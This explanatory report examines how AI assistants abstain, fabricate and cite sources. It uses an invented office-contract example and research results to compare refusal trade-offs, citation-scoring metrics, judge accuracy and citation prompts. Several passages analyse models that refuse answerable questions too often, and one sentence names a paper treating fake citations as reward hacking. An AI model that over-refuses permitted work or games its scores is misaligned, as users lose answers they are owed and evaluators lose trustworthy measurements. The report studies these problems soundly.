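AA-Omniscience tests models without giving them any passages, so its results can't show what a model would do with a contract that doesn't mention the price. A model that abstains without documents may still answer wrongly when the documents it receives are insufficient. Of the three 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question without documents, but it had the highest share of wrong answers when it received insufficient passages. GPT-4o abstained least without documents and had the lowest share of wrong answers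 with insufficient passages. The question sets differed and three models can't establish a pattern, but a company that picks a model for its low AA-Omniscience rate should still test it on questions that the company's own records can't answer.

### The cost of abstaining too readily

An assistant that always refuses never fabricates, and nobody would use it. A real experiment gives a sense of the trade-off. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained versions of a small model, LLaMA3-8B, to answer general-knowledge questions using five Wikipedia passages each. One version earned a reward only for right answers, so it had no reason to abstain. Another learned to abstain when it was likely to be wrong. On one question set, Natural Questions, their scores work out to these rounded counts per 100 questions:

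| Policy | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuse when unsure | 27 | 12 | 61 |

The cautious policy avoids 38 wrong answers and gives up 22 right ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. The first policy scores 49 − 50*k* and the cautious one scores 27 − 12*k*. The cautious policy therefore scores higher if a wrong answer does more than about 0.58 (22/38) times as much harm as a right answer does good.

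For the Harbor renewal date, *k* is probably far above 1, because missing the notice deadline could commit the company to another term in the warehouse. For a question about which channel has the summer party photos, *k* may be close to zero.

Refusals also burden employees, who then have to search by hand or interrupt a colleague. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each refusal raises the break-even value of *k* to about 0.74. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that an employee who gets 61 refusals in 100 questions may give up on the assistant altogether.

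Stronger models show the same trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got 63% of questions right on an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, and Argon got 50%. Their hallucination rates of 51% and 15% imply about 19 and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon gave 13 fewer right answers than Astra, but also about 11 fewer wrong ones, and their net scores were close, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. That score counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, a weighting that suits few workplaces.

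### Teaching a model to abstain

The simplest way to get an assistant to decline questions it can't answer is to instruct it to. When Zhang and colleagues simply told LLaMA3-8B to answer if it was confident and otherwise to say "I don't know", it got 27 of every 100 questions right and 37 wrong, and refused 36. Researchers at Amazon found that a citation prompt produced more refusals, so asking for citations may have a similar effect.

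CalibraRL, the training method behind the cautious policy in the table, kept the same 27 right answers and cut the wrong ones from 37 to 12. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training favors the attempts that earn more reward. A right answer starts at +1 and a wrong one at −1. The method then subtracts half the square of the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the model's confidence, which is the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote. A wrong answer earns about −1.41 at 90% confidence (−1 − 0.5 × 0.9²) and about −1.05 at 30%.

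The reward for abstaining depends on how the other attempts at the same question turned out. If the model answered five times and got one right, the method estimates an 89% probability that its true accuracy on that question is below one half, and an abstention earns +0.39. If it got four of the five right, an abstention earns −0.39. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labeling them.

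Zhang and colleagues tested only two small models on short questions with public answers, and the habit didn't always carry over to new material. A version trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, where questions often require facts from several documents. A company's tickets and chat messages differ from trivia more than HotpotQA does, so a vendor would need to test the habit again on office questions.

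Simpler training can increase wrong answers. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, including 400 questions with insufficient context whose answers they had replaced with "I don't know". On Musique, the model's abstentions then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples may have taught it to always give an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an older method called R-Tuning, which bases its refusal examples on gaps in the model's own knowledge, produced a cautious model. It refused about 64 of 100 questions, got 14 wrong and got only 22 right.

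A separate check can decide whether the assistant should answer. Joren and colleagues had one model judge whether the passages were sufficient and asked the answering model how confident it was. A simple formula combined the two signals into a score, and the system withheld answers that scored below a chosen threshold. A company could set a high threshold for questions about contract terms and a low one for questions about party photos without retraining anything. Combining the signals raised accuracy among the answered questions by more than 10% in the best case, compared with using confidence alone, but it brought no improvement for Gemma on the Musique dataset.

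The researchers decided against refusing whenever the passages are insufficient, because their models often answered such questions correctly anyway. That objection is much weaker in an office, where a right answer without support in the records is mostly luck. The rule still depends on a judge to decide whether the passages are sufficient. Their best judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time on the 115 questions, so it would sometimes block a good answer or let a fabricated one through.

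Slack lists "content thresholds to prevent hallucination" among its AI guardrails but doesn't explain what they measure. One plausible version is a minimum relevance score for retrieved messages, which would help when the workspace has nothing about Harbor. It would do little for the price question, because the signed contract is highly relevant but doesn't contain the figure. A threshold that checks whether the retrieved records contain enough information to answer the question could catch that case. A buyer could ask Slack which kind it uses and how often it blocks answers that the records support.

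The assistant could also keep searching. Rashtchian and Juan describe a Google system that splits a complex business question into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers. This should help if the price rise is in an email that the first search missed. If two managers agreed on it by phone and nobody wrote it down, more searching will only return more documents about Harbor.

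Most of these experiments also treat each response as a single answer or a single refusal, but office questions often have several parts. If the employee asks when the contract renews and how much the price rises, a full refusal withholds a date that the contract supports. A better reply gives September 30 with a link to the contract and says that the retrieved records don't mention a price rise.

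## How are citation accuracy and faithfulness measured?

An evaluator scores an answer's citations by splitting the answer into parts, comparing each part with a source and counting the results. The same text can get very different scores depending on what the evaluator chooses to count.

Suppose an employee asks what to know about the Harbor renewal. The assistant receives the chat message as record 1, the signed contract as record 2 and the draft as record 3, then writes five sentences.

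| Sentence | Records cited | What the records support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Harbor contract renews on September 30. | 2 | Record 2 supports it |
| 2. A chat message gave June 30, but the companies signed a new contract in January 2026. | 1, 2 | Record 1 supports the first half and record 2 the second |
| 3. Either side can stop the renewal by giving 60 days' notice. | 1, 2 | Record 2 supports it, but record 1 doesn't mention notice |
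| 4. The price rises 5% at renewal. | 2 | No record supports it |
| 5. Harbor usually accepts late notice. | None | No record supports it |

Sentences 4 and 5 have no basis in the records, so this is a fabricated answer.

### Six scores for one answer

Much of the later work builds on two measures from ALCE, the 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited records fully support. The judge reads all the records a sentence cites together, and a sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation counts if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these are true:

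- The cited record does not support the sentence on its own.
- The sentence's other citations still support it without that record.

The two records support sentence 2 only when taken together, so both citations count. In sentence 3, the chat message adds no support, so its citation doesn't count.

*Cite Before You Speak* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines four more rates for a shopping assistant at Amazon. The table shows all six measures applied to the Harbor answer.

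| Measure | Formula | Harbor answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Sentences that their cited records fully support ÷ all sentences | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| Citation precision | Citations that contribute to support ÷ all citations | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Claim grounding rate | Claims that a retrieved record supports ÷ all claims | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Correct citation rate | Citations whose record supports the whole sentence on its own ÷ all citations | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
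| Perfect sentence rate | Cited sentences where every citation passes that test ÷ all cited sentences | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
| Share of sentences cited | Sentences with a citation ÷ all sentences | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |

The claim grounding rate is calculated over six claims because sentence 2 makes two. Sentence 2 also accounts for much of the gap between the scores. Its sourcing is sound, but it fails Amazon's citation tests because they check each record alone. Amazon's system showed a similar gap on one set of real shopping questions, scoring 95% for claim grounding and 50% for perfect sentences.

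Deleting every marker except the one in sentence 1 raises citation precision, the correct citation rate and the perfect sentence rate to 100%, and lowers citation recall to 20%. The claim grounding rate stays at 67% because the text hasn't changed. It is the only one of the six metrics that measures fabrication directly, and the only one that allows a fair comparison between answers with and without citations.

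Many answers can contain a fabrication even when the claim grounding rate is high. If 95% of claims are grounded, each answer contains ten claims, and errors occur independently, then about 40% of answers contain at least one fabrication (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the errors cluster in a few answers, the share could be as low as 5%. To measure how many answers contain fabrications, an evaluator has to count the affected answers as well as the ungrounded claims.

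### How an evaluator splits and judges an answer

ALCE splits answers at sentence boundaries, while Zeng and colleagues ask a language model to break them into claims. A sentence can be unclear on its own. If sentence 3 began with "It ends if", a judge reading only that sentence wouldn't know what "it" was. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a citation benchmark from Amazon's cloud division, therefore puts all of an answer's statements in one prompt when the model identifies where each came from.

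The evaluator also needs a rule for matching citations to sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examines web research reports, where one marker often covers several sentences. The software used in the study applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If sentences 4 and 5 of the Harbor answer changed places, the contract would count as the source for the claim about late notice under this rule, but the claim would still count as uncited under ALCE.

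The evaluator then gives each sentence and its source to an entailment judge. ALCE uses TRUE, a model trained on text pairs that people labeled for entailment. It returns 1 if the source supports the sentence and 0 otherwise. Many newer evaluations prompt a general-purpose language model instead. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to check whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear in the source and match it. In their example, a report says that a Taylor series (a way to approximate a mathematical function) is a finite sum, and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails.

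Some evaluations add a middle grade. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Dividing the points by the number of citations judged gives weighted precision, and dividing them by the number of sentences gives weighted recall. To save money, they judged only the first citation in each sentence. On the Harbor answer, sentence 1 would earn 1 point, sentence 2 would earn 0.5, and sentence 3 would earn 0 because it cites the chat message first. Weighted recall would be 30%, or 50% if the two markers in sentence 3 were swapped.

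Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. For CiteEval, three people separately reviewed each item and decided whether each statement came from the retrieved passages, the user's question, an earlier part of the answer or the model's own knowledge. For statements from the passages, they also proposed corrections to the citations and rated the citations from 1 to 5.

Human labels contain errors too. Thakur and colleagues gave another person 537 cases where GPT-4o and a human judge had disagreed. That person agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases and with the original judge in about a third. Some of the original judges had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others may have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

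### How often judges are wrong

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a judge and a person each mark 90% of citations as good, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 91% observed agreement, kappa in this example is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

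In ALCE, TRUE matched human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% on citation precision (kappa 0.525). *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test drawn from seven existing datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scores judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two groups. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only about 80%.

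GPT-4 without such training was often too lenient, accepting about two-thirds of the unsupported claims in one set of search-engine answers. Asking it to reason first cut that to about 39%, but also made it reject more of the supported claims. Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66% to missed details. In one example, the model accepted the claim that a party leader had become a traitor, although the source said the leader "fell out of favor with the regime". Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators could see a whole web page while the model saw only an extract.

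CiteEval compared automatic scores with people's ratings. For individual statements, ALCE's recall measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar measure with GPT-4o as the judge reached 0.61, and CiteEval's own measure reached 0.73. Part of the difference arises because people marked a citation down if it was redundant or if a more credible source was available, which an entailment judge doesn't measure. For the 60-day notice period, such a judge would accept a citation to the Harbor draft, even though a careful colleague would prefer the signed contract.

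Newer judges can be too strict. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one web research report with planted errors. The judges rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources supported. More expensive models were not reliably better.

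Errors of this size could badly distort a company's results. Suppose 90% of an assistant's citations are good, and the judge wrongly rejects 18% of good citations and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. It will report that 74% are good (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.05). If it wrongly rejects 47% of good citations, it will report 48%. A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − wrongly accepted share) ÷ (1 − wrongly rejected share − wrongly accepted share)

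Other recent checks found higher agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search, found kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o-mini and the majority view of three annotators. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for Chinese legal research reports. Agreement also depends on the annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three recent judge models agreed with one annotator 80% to 90% of the time and with another 90% to 95%. One of the three, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

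None of these results comes from company records. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal assistant built at Bloomberg, the financial data company, and an attempt to use a language model to judge whether retrieved passages were relevant to employees' questions. The model's judgments had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of the company's experts. Judging whether a passage is relevant is different from judging whether it supports an answer, but both may require knowing what the company's terms mean. A judge that worked well elsewhere therefore needs to be tested again on the company's own records. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checking step that passed validation on earlier data and then failed on a new collection.

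### How a good score can mislead

Leaving uncited sentences out of the count can hide fabrications. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid penalizing harmless sentences such as "Next, I will answer the question". Their version of citation recall ignores any uncited sentence that the retrieved passages don't support. This rule also removes sentence 5 of the Harbor answer, which raises recall from 60% to 75%. A safer rule would leave out only sentences that make no factual claim. LongCite-9B, a model trained to cite, got 0.56 on the CiteEval score that penalizes missing citations and 0.84 on the one that ignores uncited sentences.

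ALCE's precision scores can also be lower than those from human annotators because TRUE can't detect partial support. Another problem is that ALCE can mark useful citations as irrelevant when two sources repeat each other. Suppose sentence 2 also cited a forwarded copy of the chat message. Removing either copy would leave the sentence fully supported, so ALCE would mark both as irrelevant, even though the answer needs one of them. Qian and colleagues fix this by counting a citation if adding it to some of the others makes the sentence fully supported.

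Refusals can raise a score without improving the answers. If an assistant refuses half of its questions and grounds 80% of its answers to the rest, counting refusals as grounded raises the score from 80% to 90%. CiteEval leaves refusals out of its citation scores. A report is most useful to a company when it gives the refusal rate separately, along with how many of the refused questions the assistant could have answered from the records.

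Longer answers have more chances to include a fabrication, and they also tend to leave out more citations. Across the models in CiteEval, the average number of statements per answer correlated with the share of statements lacking a citation (0.68). A new version of an assistant might therefore score better because it writes less. An evaluator can check for this by comparing answers of similar length.

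The word "grounded" can also describe a much weaker test than it suggests. Kabra and colleagues call an answer grounded if it cites at least one document that experts had approved for the question. They count a hallucination only when an answer cites a document that the search had not retrieved. If experts had approved the signed contract, the Harbor answer would be grounded and free of hallucinations under these definitions, despite its two fabrications. The measures do show whether the assistant finds good documents and avoids invented links, but they don't show whether its sentences are supported. (Kabra and colleagues also measured how much of each answer's wording appeared in the cited documents. That is a stricter check, but an answer that changed "60 days" to "90 days" would still share most of its wording with the contract.)

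A judge's scores also become less reliable when the system uses that judge to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. The selected answers had a recall of 83.9% according to the judge, but 79.3% according to people. Without this selection, the two scores were almost equal, at 75.3% and 74.7%. If a product uses a judge to filter its answers, people or a different judge should do the final evaluation.

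### Why support scores can't show which source the model used

Support scores can't establish faithfulness (whether the model used the cited source) because they compare only the finished sentence with the source. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without seeing any passages, then cited the closest passage for each sentence. On one set of factual questions, the cited passages fully supported 26.7% of the sentences. The model couldn't have used any of those passages, so none of the citations was faithful.

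Other familiar measures have the same limitation. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which tested answers to scientific questions, found that leading models generally scored higher on text similarity because they drew on what they had learned in training rather than on the retrieved text. Zeng and colleagues' "evidence utilization rate" counts a record as used whenever the answer cites it, but a faithfulness test needs to check whether the cited record was actually used.

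To test whether an answer depends on its sources, the tester has to change the sources and check whether the answer changes. The tester could remove the signed contract from the prompt and ask for the Harbor renewal date again. If the model still answers September 30, it didn't need the contract. The tester could also change the date in the contract to September 15, and a model that relies on the contract should then answer September 15.

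Duplicate information complicates both tests. The Harbor draft contains the same 60-day notice period as the contract, so removing the contract might not change sentence 3 even if the model had relied on the contract. The tester can alter the clause in one file at a time and see which version the answer follows. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester needs to run the original records several times for comparison.

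### Testing a company's own assistant

The most useful test questions come from the assistant's own logs. Kabra and colleagues drew about 500 from a month-long pilot in which 55 employees asked around 4,000 questions. A random sample measures the assistant's overall performance, but it may include very few questions about contracts or other high-stakes subjects. The company can sample and report on those questions separately.

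For each question, the evaluator should save the answer and the exact records that the model received, because a later search may return different ones. Two people who have permission to read those records then label each claim separately, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it. They choose one of three labels:

- The cited record supports the claim.
- Another retrieved record supports it.
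- No retrieved record supports it.

The last label identifies fabrications, while the second identifies missing or wrong citations. A third person can settle disagreements.

Suppose the sample has 200 answers and 24 of them contain a fabrication, a rate of 12%. Kabra and colleagues use a standard approximation for the 95% margin of error, where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

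The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The 200 answers may contain more than 1,000 claims, but using that number for *n* would make the interval too narrow, because errors in the same answer often share a cause. The formula also fails when the sample contains no fabrications, since it gives a margin of zero. A common rule then is to use 3 ÷ *n* as the upper limit, which is 1.5% for 200 answers.

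A sample of 200 questions is often too small to compare two versions of an assistant. If the old version fabricates 12% of its answers on one set of 200 questions and the new version fabricates 8% on another, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the new version might be no better. The margin would fall to 4 points with roughly 430 answers per version. Giving both versions the same questions usually helps too, because it removes differences in difficulty between the samples.

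An automatic judge can make human labeling more efficient. Suppose it checks 5,000 answers, passes 90% and flags 10%. People then label 100 random answers from each group and find fabrications in 4 of the passed answers and 70 of the flagged ones. The estimated rate is 10.6% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 70%), with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a margin of about 4.3 points at that rate and contain only about 21 fabricated answers to study.

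## Does asking a model to cite make it fabricate less?

Asking for citations probably reduces fabrication in some models, but part of the improvement seems to come from models declining to answer, and published comparisons conflict on the rest. The most impressive result is from Amazon's shopping assistant, where a prompt that asked for citations cut unsupported claims by almost three-quarters. Smaller comparisons found gains for some models and a large loss for another. None of these comparisons used employees' questions about company records.

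### Three changes that usually arrive together

A company that switches from an ordinary chatbot to an assistant with citations usually changes three things at once. For the Harbor question, the prompt could grow in these steps:

1. The prompt contains only the question.
2. It also contains the three Harbor records.
3. It also tells the model to use only those records.
4. It also tells the model to cite a record for each claim.

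To find out what citing does, a researcher has to compare step 4 with step 3. A comparison with step 1 would also include the effects of the records and the "use only" instruction. The records alone make an enormous difference, and the "use only" instruction should also help, because without it the model might add that supply contracts often include a yearly price increase. The widely copied prompt by Gao and colleagues contains both the "use only" instruction and the instruction to cite, so a company that adopts it and sees fewer fabrications can't tell which one helped.

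Asking a model to cite leads it to leave out claims it can't cite. It may also reduce fabrication because cited text in the training data probably stays closer to its sources than ordinary prose does.

But asking for citations could also have no effect, or increase fabrication. The marker usually comes after the claim, so the model has already written the claim by the time it looks for a source. If the prompt demands a citation in every sentence, the easiest way to comply is to attach an available document, whether or not it supports the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models tended to open with an unsupported yes or no, with citations coming one or two sentences later.

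### Amazon's shopping assistant

Zeng and colleagues compared three prompts for a model that answers shoppers' questions from product descriptions, reviews and earlier customer questions. The basic prompt supplied this material and asked for an answer. The guided prompt added instructions and examples for shopping questions, without mentioning citations. The citation prompt told the model to cite its sources as it wrote.

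The study used two sets of questions. The first set repeated the question "What do customers say about the pros and cons?" for many products, so nearly all the retrieved reviews were relevant. The second came from real conversations, where only 41.1% of the retrieved material was relevant. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether the retrieved material supported each claim. The table shows the share of claims it judged unsupported.

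| Prompt | Pros-and-cons questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.09% | Not reported |
| Guided | 3.48% | 16.14% |
| Citation | 1.35% | 4.54% |

On the real questions, grounded claims rose from 83.86% to 95.46%, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. Amazon advertises this as a 13.83% improvement, which is the relative gain (95.46 ÷ 83.86 = 1.1383). Equivalently, the share of ungrounded claims fell by 72%.

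Many answers may still have contained a fabrication. If each answer made five claims and the errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one ungrounded claim would have fallen from about 59% to 21%.

On the pros-and-cons questions, switching from the basic prompt to the guided one, which didn't ask for citations, reduced ungrounded claims by 2.6 points. The citation prompt reduced them by another 2.1. A company that compares a cited assistant with a carelessly prompted one will attribute both reductions to citations.

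Zeng and colleagues don't print their prompts, so a reader can't check whether the citation prompt also contained a stricter instruction to stay within the evidence. They also don't report how many real questions they used, without which a reader can't calculate a margin of error. Their introduction gives a rate of about 3% for ungrounded claims in the assistant's responses, far below the 16% that the guided prompt produced on real questions, and they don't explain the difference. If 3% is closer to what shoppers saw, there were far fewer ungrounded claims for citations to prevent.

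### How much of the gain came from refusals?

Zeng and colleagues also picked 60 real questions for which none of the retrieved material was relevant. In a typical one, the user asks for reviews from people who have owned a product for more than a year, but no review mentions owning it that long. With the citation prompt, all 60 responses contained a refusal, such as "I don't have enough information about...". With the guided prompt, only 22 of the 60 responses (36.67%) fully matched the product facts.

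These two results use different measures. A response that admits no review covers long-term wear and then invents something about the stitching would count as a refusal signal but wouldn't match the facts. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that asking for citations made the model much more likely to abstain. It doesn't show how often the model, when asked to cite, refused questions that the reviews did answer.

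Refusals could explain most of the main result. Suppose that a fifth of the claims written with the guided prompt came from unanswerable questions, and that 60% of those claims were ungrounded, compared with 5% of the others. The overall rate would be 16% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%), almost exactly what Amazon found. Now suppose the citation prompt turned every answer to an unanswerable question into a refusal and changed nothing else. The ungrounded share would drop to 5% if the judge left refusals out of the count, or to 4% if it counted them as grounded claims, compared with the 4.54% Amazon found with the citation prompt.

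The numbers in this example are invented, so it shows only that refusals could explain the gain. Results on the pros-and-cons questions suggest that refusals don't explain all of it. The reviews nearly always contained enough material to answer those questions, and the citation prompt still cut ungrounded claims from 3.48% to 1.35%.

Shorter answers are another possible explanation, and Zeng and colleagues don't report answer lengths. Writing less improves a rate per claim when the model mostly drops its weakest claims. For Harbor, a company would be glad to lose the invented price rise but not the 60-day notice period, and the claim grounding rate would not reflect the missing notice period.

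A stricter system can refuse to answer when the model doesn't cite correctly. The software in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* rejects answers whose citations have an invalid structure and lets the model retry up to three times. If the last retry fails, it returns a message that the documents can't answer the question. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been right because the passages lacked explicit evidence, but in other cases the software may have discarded a good answer because its citation was badly formed.

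Amazon's improvement also didn't depend on accurate citations. On the real questions, only 52.48% of sentences had a citation, and only 71.13% of the citations pointed to a record that supported the whole sentence on its own. That test is strict, but the claims were still much better than their citations. Perhaps the instruction to cite makes the model rely more on the sources in general, without making it check each sentence as it writes.

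### What Amazon's live test measured

Amazon then ran a two-week experiment with more than 10 million customers, half of whom got the new answers. Customer engagement rose by 3% to 10%, depending on where in the store the assistant appeared. This is good evidence that shoppers liked something about the change, but it isn't evidence about fabrication, because people can engage more with a wrong answer and links to reviews give them more to click.

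Adding the citation instruction also made other features of Amazon's assistant worse. The assistant used one prompt for several features, including product recommendations that needed no citations, and the model sometimes added citations where none belonged. The engineers solved this by putting the instruction in a separate block at the end and hiding that block from the model when it writes for other features. A workplace assistant that also drafts emails and summarizes meetings could have the same problem.

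The direction of Amazon's result probably carries over to offices, because an office search can also return mostly irrelevant material, as the simpler searches did in Sun and colleagues' simulated company. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Shoppers usually ask about one product, and reviews are short, but an employee's question may require a contract, its amendment and a chat thread, and a model can cite all three while connecting them wrongly.

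### Prompts that differ only in the citation instruction

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, came closer to isolating the effect of the instruction to cite, and they published both prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to base its answer strictly on the context. In the citation prompt, they were just as strict and also told the model to put bracketed numbers after sentences that the evidence supports. They presented the source text in the citation prompt as numbered sentences, so the format differed slightly as well.

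Long and colleagues tested four models on everyday questions, biomedical questions, and science questions whose passages contained deliberately false facts. Two automatic tools scored how well the passages supported each answer. A judge model also compared pairs of answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. The researchers converted these choices into chess-style ratings, where 1,500 is average and higher is better.

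| Model | Support score, plain | Support score, citations | Judge's rating, plain | Judge's rating, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 1,493 | 1,424 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 1,536 | 1,485 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 1,502 | 1,443 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 1,477 | 1,477 |

The two kinds of score favor different prompts. Asking for citations raised the average support score for three models, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-72B on everyday questions. But the judge preferred the plain prompt for three models and had no preference for DeepSeek-V3. Its preference was modest. On the Elo scale, it was equivalent to choosing the plain answer in about 57% to 60% of direct comparisons.

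The judge looked only for distortion, such as changing the Harbor notice period from 60 days to 90, and false links between unrelated facts, such as claiming that the companies moved the renewal date because of a dispute mentioned elsewhere. Long and colleagues describe fabrication as a third kind of error but report no ratings for it. The support scores are therefore a closer measure of fabrication, since a claim with no basis in the passages should lower them. The two results could both be right if citing led the models to invent less but distort more, though nobody has tested that explanation.

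The prompts may also have produced answers of quite different lengths. Long and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly another model predicts the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 134.8 with the plain prompt and 25.2 with the citation prompt. A perplexity as high as 134.8 can mean that many answers were only a few words long, and support tools may score a bare phrase differently from a full sentence.

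Mistral-7B's support scores fell on all three sets of questions when it was asked to cite, so companies can't assume the instruction is harmless. It is an old, small model and may have had trouble answering and formatting citations at the same time. Current models should do this better, but a company that replaces its assistant's model would still be wise to repeat the comparison.

Long and colleagues got higher support scores with another method, which had the models copy whole sentences from the passages and put them in a sensible order. Average scores ranged from 88 to 92 across the four models, partly because a passage automatically supports any sentence copied from it. The copied answers were often less fluent.

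In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compared two prompts that differed even less. One was the prompt by Gao and colleagues, and the other was the same prompt without the sentences about citing. Both told the model to use only the provided search results. The questions came from ELI5, an online forum where people ask for simple explanations of how things work.

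| Model | Citation instruction | Correctness | Sentences fully supported by their sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Yes | 9.9 | 46.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | No | 11.3 | 34.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 11.8 | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 13.0 | 20.1% |

Correctness here means how much of a reference answer the response contained. Qi and colleagues ignored the models' own citations so that they could measure support the same way for both prompts. Their software examined the model's internal calculations to find which documents influenced each sentence, and an entailment judge checked whether those documents supported that sentence.

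Without the citation instruction, the answers were slightly more correct but had less support. This makes sense if the models were adding facts from memory. ELI5 questions are about the world in general, and a model may have learned a good explanation that the search missed. In an office, that extra correctness would mostly disappear, because the Harbor contract was not in the model's training data, but the loss of support would remain. The experiment is therefore mildly encouraging about citations in workplace assistants, even though the answers were slightly less correct with the citation instruction.

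The experiment was small, with two models from 2023, and the software may have missed some documents that supported a sentence. The models also followed the citation instruction poorly, leaving 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences uncited in an earlier check with the same prompt. As with Amazon's assistant, the instruction seems to have affected the text more than the labeling.

### Training a model to cite

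Models can be trained to cite, so that citing depends less on the prompt. In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a model write many different cited answers to each question. A second model checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and only the better answers went into the training data. Training also gave more weight to words that carry facts, such as names and dates, than to words like "the".

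On short biographies, the new method scored 83.4 on FactScore, which measures the share of individual facts that are correct according to a reference source. A version trained in the ordinary way on a few cited examples scored 78.7. The new method also raised the share of sentences with full citation support from 69.3% to 92.7%.

This shows that better citation training can accompany fewer false statements, but it doesn't isolate the effect of citing. Both versions wrote citations, and Aly and colleagues didn't train a version on similarly filtered answers without citation markers. The filter directly favors well-supported sentences, so it might have produced the same gain without the markers.

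A simple rule about abstaining helped more than the new citation training did. Requiring the model to decline when no passage title matched the person's name raised the ordinary version's score from 78.7 to 86.1. With both the rule and the new training, the score was 88.9. Once the system abstained in the obvious cases, the advantage of the new training shrank from 4.7 points to 2.8.

Closer attention to the passages also made answers less informative when the search was poor. On ELI5 questions, people rated the new method's answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.13 for the ordinary version, though each average came from only 30 answers. The search had often returned little useful material, and the model kept to what was there. For an employee, an incomplete answer about Harbor is usually better than a full one with an invented price. Aly and colleagues also warn against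 assuming that better-cited answers are more factual, since the cited passage can itself be wrong.

*C²-Cite* (2026) does include a comparison with training without markers, and the result is less favorable. A model trained on scientific answers with citations gave less correct answers than one trained on the same data without them. *C²-Cite* suggests that the markers disrupt writing patterns the model has already learned. Its own method ties each marker more closely to the content of its source, and reportedly keeps correctness high. Like the ELI5 result, this finding is about correctness, and a less correct answer isn't necessarily more fabricated.

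### When the citation is in the question

Two recent benchmarks put citations in the prompt, as part of a claim the model has to assess. Their results seem to show that citations cause hallucination, the opposite of Amazon's result, but neither benchmark requires the model to cite anything or supplies a passage it could check.

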